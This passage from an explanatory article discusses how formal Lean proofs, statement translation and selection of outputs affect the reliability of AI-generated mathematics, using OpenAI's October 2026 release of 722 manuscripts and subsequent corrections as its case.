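For a general theorem, the strictest check is a formal proof. A person or a model writes the statement and every step of the argument in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the ones before, so an invalid argument fails even if it is persuasive. The FAR for the statement as written is practically zero, so a developer can draw any number of candidates without the accepted ones getting worse. The TAR can be low, because a correct proof in ordinary language doesn't pass until someone formalises it, which still takes a lot of work for research mathematics.

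Lean lets an author mark a step as unproved with the word "sorry", or add an axiom that assumes what the proof should establish. Anyone can find either loophole by searching the files. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reports on ten formal proofs that OpenAI published in August 2026. The proofs' main files contained no "sorry" and no added axioms.

Lean's kernel can't check whether a formal statement matches the intended question. As noze explains, a person has to read the translation, and a mistake there causes no error message. The result is a true theorem about something else. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the translation leaves out the requirement that the two numbers be prime, the statement becomes trivial, and Lean will correctly accept a proof of it.

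Selection makes translation mistakes more common among the successes, as it did with the misread problems in the Erdős study. Suppose a developer translates 1,000 open problems into Lean, and 20 of the translations contain mistakes that make the problems easy. A model proves 18 of those 20 and 49 of the 980 faithful translations. All 67 proofs are valid, but 27% of them answer the wrong question, compared with the 2% of translations that were faulty.

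Reading a statement still takes far less work than reading a proof. One of OpenAI's October papers takes 199 pages to prove that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, has no zeros in a certain region. Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function in Lean's standard mathematical library, which leaves few places where a mistranslation could occur.

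### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

That paper was one of 722 manuscripts on 372 problems that OpenAI published on 6 October 2026. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company had given an internal model about 4,000 problems, so it published results on about 9% of them. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). The average result used about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

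OpenAI used a single prompt per problem, but its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, gives no rule for choosing which outputs to publish. It refers readers to the accompanying repository for details of how the model obtained the results. The choice could have rested on the model's own assessment, a separate verifier, Lean, human readers or some combination, so errors in these papers can't be counted as failures of self-grading. *First Proof submissions*, which covers an earlier set of research-level proofs, explains that for some problems OpenAI presented the best of a few attempts, as chosen by people.

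Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. A formal check in Lean would reject a proof containing this kind of invalid step. One accepted mistake can also spread when papers build on each other. A proof in the same release about whether equations have solutions in fractions relies on two other new results from the release, so a selector would have to judge all three results correctly.

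By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had counted 14 more papers that needed repairs, which they regard as normal for research mathematics. These numbers can't yet serve as an error rate, since they include only mistakes readers had found in four days. By then, 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof, but nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.
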